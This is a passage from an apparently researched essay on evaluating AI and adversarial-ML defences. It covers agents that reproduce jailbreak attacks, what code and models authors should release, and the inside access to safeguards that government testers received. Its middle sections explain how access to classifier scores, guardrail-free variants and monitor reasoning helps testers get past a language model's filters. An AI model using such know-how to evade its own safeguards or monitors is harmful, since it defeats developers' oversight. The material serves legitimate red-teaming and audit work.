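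| Code only | Used as the baseline | Not tested |
| Paper and code | No better than code only, sometimes worse | 86.3% mean success rate |

The findings are compatible because code covers most of the procedure described in the paper, and in more detail. The paper may therefore add little for someone who has the code, but a reader without the code still lacks the defaults, the formatting and the retry rules.

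It is tempting to go further and combine the two results. Let $V$ be an agent's performance with a given set of materials. Then

$$\big[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{paper})\big] - \big[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{code})\big] = V(\text{code}) - V(\text{paper}).$$

The two brackets can't be combined here because $V$ means something different in each. If $V$ meant the same thing in both, and the first bracket were about 20 points and the second about zero, code alone would beat the paper alone by about 20 points.

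Extra detail helps an agent reproduce a method more directly than it helps the agent find a flaw in one. In Jailbreak Foundry, the agents had to reproduce a procedure that the paper describes and the code specifies more fully. In AutoAdvExBench, they had to find a weakness that the defence's creators had missed or denied. Neither the paper nor the code states that weakness, so an agent that understood the defence perfectly would still have to design an attack.

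Many attempts in AutoAdvExBench failed because the agent couldn't turn the research code into a working forward pass. Jailbreak Foundry largely avoided this problem because its agents only had to read the original code and the shared library handled most of the routine work. The agents could use any detail they found in the original code when writing a new program.

Fang and colleagues also used newer models than Carlini and colleagues, who reported their finding in March 2025. The newer models included Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the coder.

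One of Fang and colleagues' tests suggests that the quality of the reading matters. GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when they gave the planner's job to a different model, Kimi K2.5, but only to 94% when they removed the planner. A bad plan was therefore much worse than no plan, even though the official code was available. The test covered one attack with a single run per condition, but it shows one way extra text could harm an agent that already has the code, an effect Carlini and colleagues sometimes saw.

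A direct test of how much the code helps would have the same agents attack the same defences with only the paper, only the code, and both. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) takes repositories that reproduced their papers' results and removes the contents of selected functions, so that an agent has to rebuild the missing parts from the paper. It also deletes the numerical results from the paper so that the agent can't copy them. Researchers could use this method to vary more finely how much of a defence's code an agent sees, for example by removing only the purifier or only a rounding step, and measure how much harder each omission makes the attack.

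## What should authors release, and what should evaluators be given?

The 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues includes failing to release the code and trained model in its checklist of flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness. Withholding them makes errors in an evaluation much harder to detect, though it doesn't cause those errors.

### What a complete release contains

Carlini and colleagues ask authors for the full source code, the trained model that produced the published results, an installation guide that lists every dependency, and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, repeat the advice on code and models and add the hyperparameters, the settings that authors choose before training, such as the learning rate. Disputes over broken defences suggest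 that authors should also release the adversarial examples from their own attack and a record of every later change to the code.

| What the authors release | What an evaluator can check with it | What is hard or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code for the defence and the attack | Whether the program matches the paper, and whether a bug weakened the attack | Finding the cause of a suspicious result |
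| The trained model from the paper | Whether the published figures are right | Testing that model and not a retrained copy |
| A script that runs the whole defence | Whether an adversarial example fools the complete system | Being sure that the attack didn't skip a step |
| Exact versions of all the software | Whether the program behaves as it did for the authors | Telling a software conflict from a flaw in the method |
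| The authors' adversarial examples | Whether the attack stayed within its bound | Checking the attack without running it again |
| A record of changes, with reasons | Which version produced the published results | Telling a bug fix from a new component |

Authors should release code for the attack as well as the defence. With both, an evaluator can run several tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend, each of which needs only a small change to a working program. Raising the perturbation bound far enough should reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. If doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early. If the same attack fails on a similar network without the defence, the attack is probably at fault. When the defence uses random numbers, the evaluator should be able to fix them at one value and confirm that the attack then works.

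Releasing the trained model matters most when training takes a lot of computation, as it did for the version of ME-Net that Tramèr and colleagues had to leave untested. Also, if a retrained copy scores 30% under attack and the paper reported 45%, evaluators may not be able to tell whether their attack is better or their copy is worse. Carlini and colleagues accept small differences only when they come from the libraries used to speed up the arithmetic.

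An attack often needs its own version of the defence, for example one with a substitute gradient for a rounding step. The evaluator can check this version by running it and the authors' script for running the defence on the same images. If the outputs differ, the new version has changed the defence. Authors can make their script more trustworthy by publishing its clean accuracy on the full test set.

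Adversarial examples take up little space. A set with one for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, at 3,072 colour values per image and one byte per value, is about 31 megabytes. Anyone with the original images can subtract them from the adversarial examples to find the largest change. This check would have exposed the attack whose changes grew to 160/255.

Releasing the examples from every attack also allows a stricter measure of robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

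$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a \in A}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, $a(x_i)$ is the altered version of image $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier still gives the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 images out of 100 and another succeeds on a different 30. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, but the classifier labels only 40 images correctly under both. Readers can't work this out from a paper that reports only one average per attack.

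A list of dependencies needs version numbers, because a library can change after publication. Authors can pin the exact version of each library and package them all in a container, a file that recreates the same software on another machine. A container may still stop working when the old libraries can't run on new graphics processors, but it should last longer than a list of library names.

Version-control systems such as Git give each saved state of a program its own identifier. If the paper prints the identifier for the code that produced its results, readers can recover that code even after the authors have changed it. The authors should record why they made each later change, whether it affects the defence or only the packaging, and the robust accuracy afterwards. Such records would have settled much of the argument over Sabre's successive releases. If the authors add a component after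 an attack breaks the defence, the attack still counts against the published method, and the new version needs its own evaluation.

### How common release has become

Carlini and Wagner could get code for only three of the ten detectors they attacked in 2017, and four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018 had complete public code. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern. About 80% of the papers provided source code. Abad and colleagues consider this high but recommend that every paper do so.

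All but two of the papers came from nine leading conferences, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. The rate also includes code that may not run. In AutoAdvExBench, 22% of the repositories worked after a few hours of effort. If the same were true of backdoor defences, an evaluator could use the code of about 18% of all the defences. The true share is probably higher, because AutoAdvExBench covered older papers. Abad and colleagues got a representative sample of the defences working, which they credit to the original authors' rigour and transparency.

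Evaluations have not improved as more code has been released. Over 73% of the backdoor defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and almost none were tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Released code did make it much easier for Abad and colleagues to check the defences' claims. In more than 3,000 experiments, they found that several defences did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their papers had claimed.

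### Testing systems whose code is private

Companies seldom publish the code of the filters and monitors that protect their language models. Outsiders can test such a system in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who can test | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Attack the system offline, modify it, and repeat each other's results | The developer can't take the release back |
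| Confidential access | Evaluators whom the developer selects | Whatever the agreement allows, up to reading the source code | Others can't repeat the tests, and the developer can end the access |
| Queries only | Any customer | Send inputs and observe the outputs | A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone don't allow a thorough audit. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internals and train it further to see what it can do. The paper also recommends giving auditors information such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, so that they can choose better tests.

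Their argument applies mainly to failed attacks, since a successful attack proves a weakness whatever access the attacker had. For language models, the weights may also matter less than other information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues seldom needed gradients, and the web-agent and guardrail attackers seemed to benefit from knowing a defence's description or rules.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't release the defences that a company runs around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for other models. In 2024, Anthropic had instead given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee.

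### What government testers gained from inside access

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described the access they gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The table compares the descriptions in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

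| Type of access | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Models with less protection | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from no protection to full safeguards |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
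| Signals from inside the safeguards | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores |
| Changes to enforcement | Some protections and account bans switched off | Not described |

Anthropic concluded that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and that the documents let them concentrate on promising areas. It restructured its safeguards after one finding, because a patch would have fixed only that attack. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI agrees that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work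 led to security improvements, but refers readers to the companies for details.

All of these organisations had reasons to present the partnership as a success, and none reports a comparison with a second team that could only send queries. It is therefore unclear how many of the weaknesses such a team would have found, though it would plausibly have found fewer because it would have had less feedback. If a filter blocks any message whose score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, a customer learns only whether $s$ is above $\tau$. A tester who sees $s$ fall from 0.99 to 0.70 knows that a change brought the message closer to passing, even though the filter blocked both versions.

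Inside access can also make a system look weaker than it would be against a real attacker. OpenAI points out that attackers would not have these tools and would risk losing their accounts. Late in the testing, AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. An evaluator can account for this by finding an attack with full access and then measuring, under normal conditions, how often it works and how soon the operator notices.

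Developers have since offered more. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes later agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the four firms may receive source code, checkpoints, training data and access to monitoring systems, and may question the engineers. Some of this work takes place inside OpenAI, and the company says public reports will follow.

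### Trade secrets and help for attackers

A company that fears competitors will copy its code can still share it with evaluators confidentially, as the recent agreements show. But everyone else must then trust a result that they can't repeat. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a list of what the developer provided and withheld, and by stating whether the developer could block or edit the report.

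The worry that released code will help attackers is strongest for a defence already in use, where secrecy can at least allow time to fix a flaw. A research defence that nobody has deployed has no users for attackers to harm, and keeping a flaw hidden may lead someone to deploy it.

Confidential testing lets the developer use that time. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI says it fixed the reported attacks within one business day. This is one favourable example, reported by OpenAI itself. Some fixes take longer, as Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards presumably did.

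### The work of maintaining code

Researchers move on to other projects, and few have time to answer questions about old code or update it for new libraries. A frozen release takes much less work. If it includes the container, the trained model and the identifier of the published version, it can remain useful without updates for as long as the container runs.

If authors package their code for release, most of the work is done only once, by the people best placed to do it. If working code saves an evaluator about twelve hours, as figures from earlier attacks suggest, two days of packaging would save more time than it took by the second evaluator. Tidying the code is less important and can introduce bugs, so it is safer to release the program that produced the results, however untidy, and add the simple script beside it.

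### Depending on the developer

An evaluator with confidential access can lose it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The company had not explained its decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

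Governments can interrupt access too. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 12 October the British government had secured a reversal (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The minister responsible was confident that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. AISI has since tested OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*).

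Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US body, reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that the government had renegotiated the existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the government's priorities. Having several evaluators in different countries reduces the damage if one loses access, but a developer or government can still restrict them all.

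An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers for access to their models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks which evaluations involved the developer. The evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models between March 2023 and April 2025 were partnerships, while those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had no company involvement. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so METR didn't need the company's permission to test the models.
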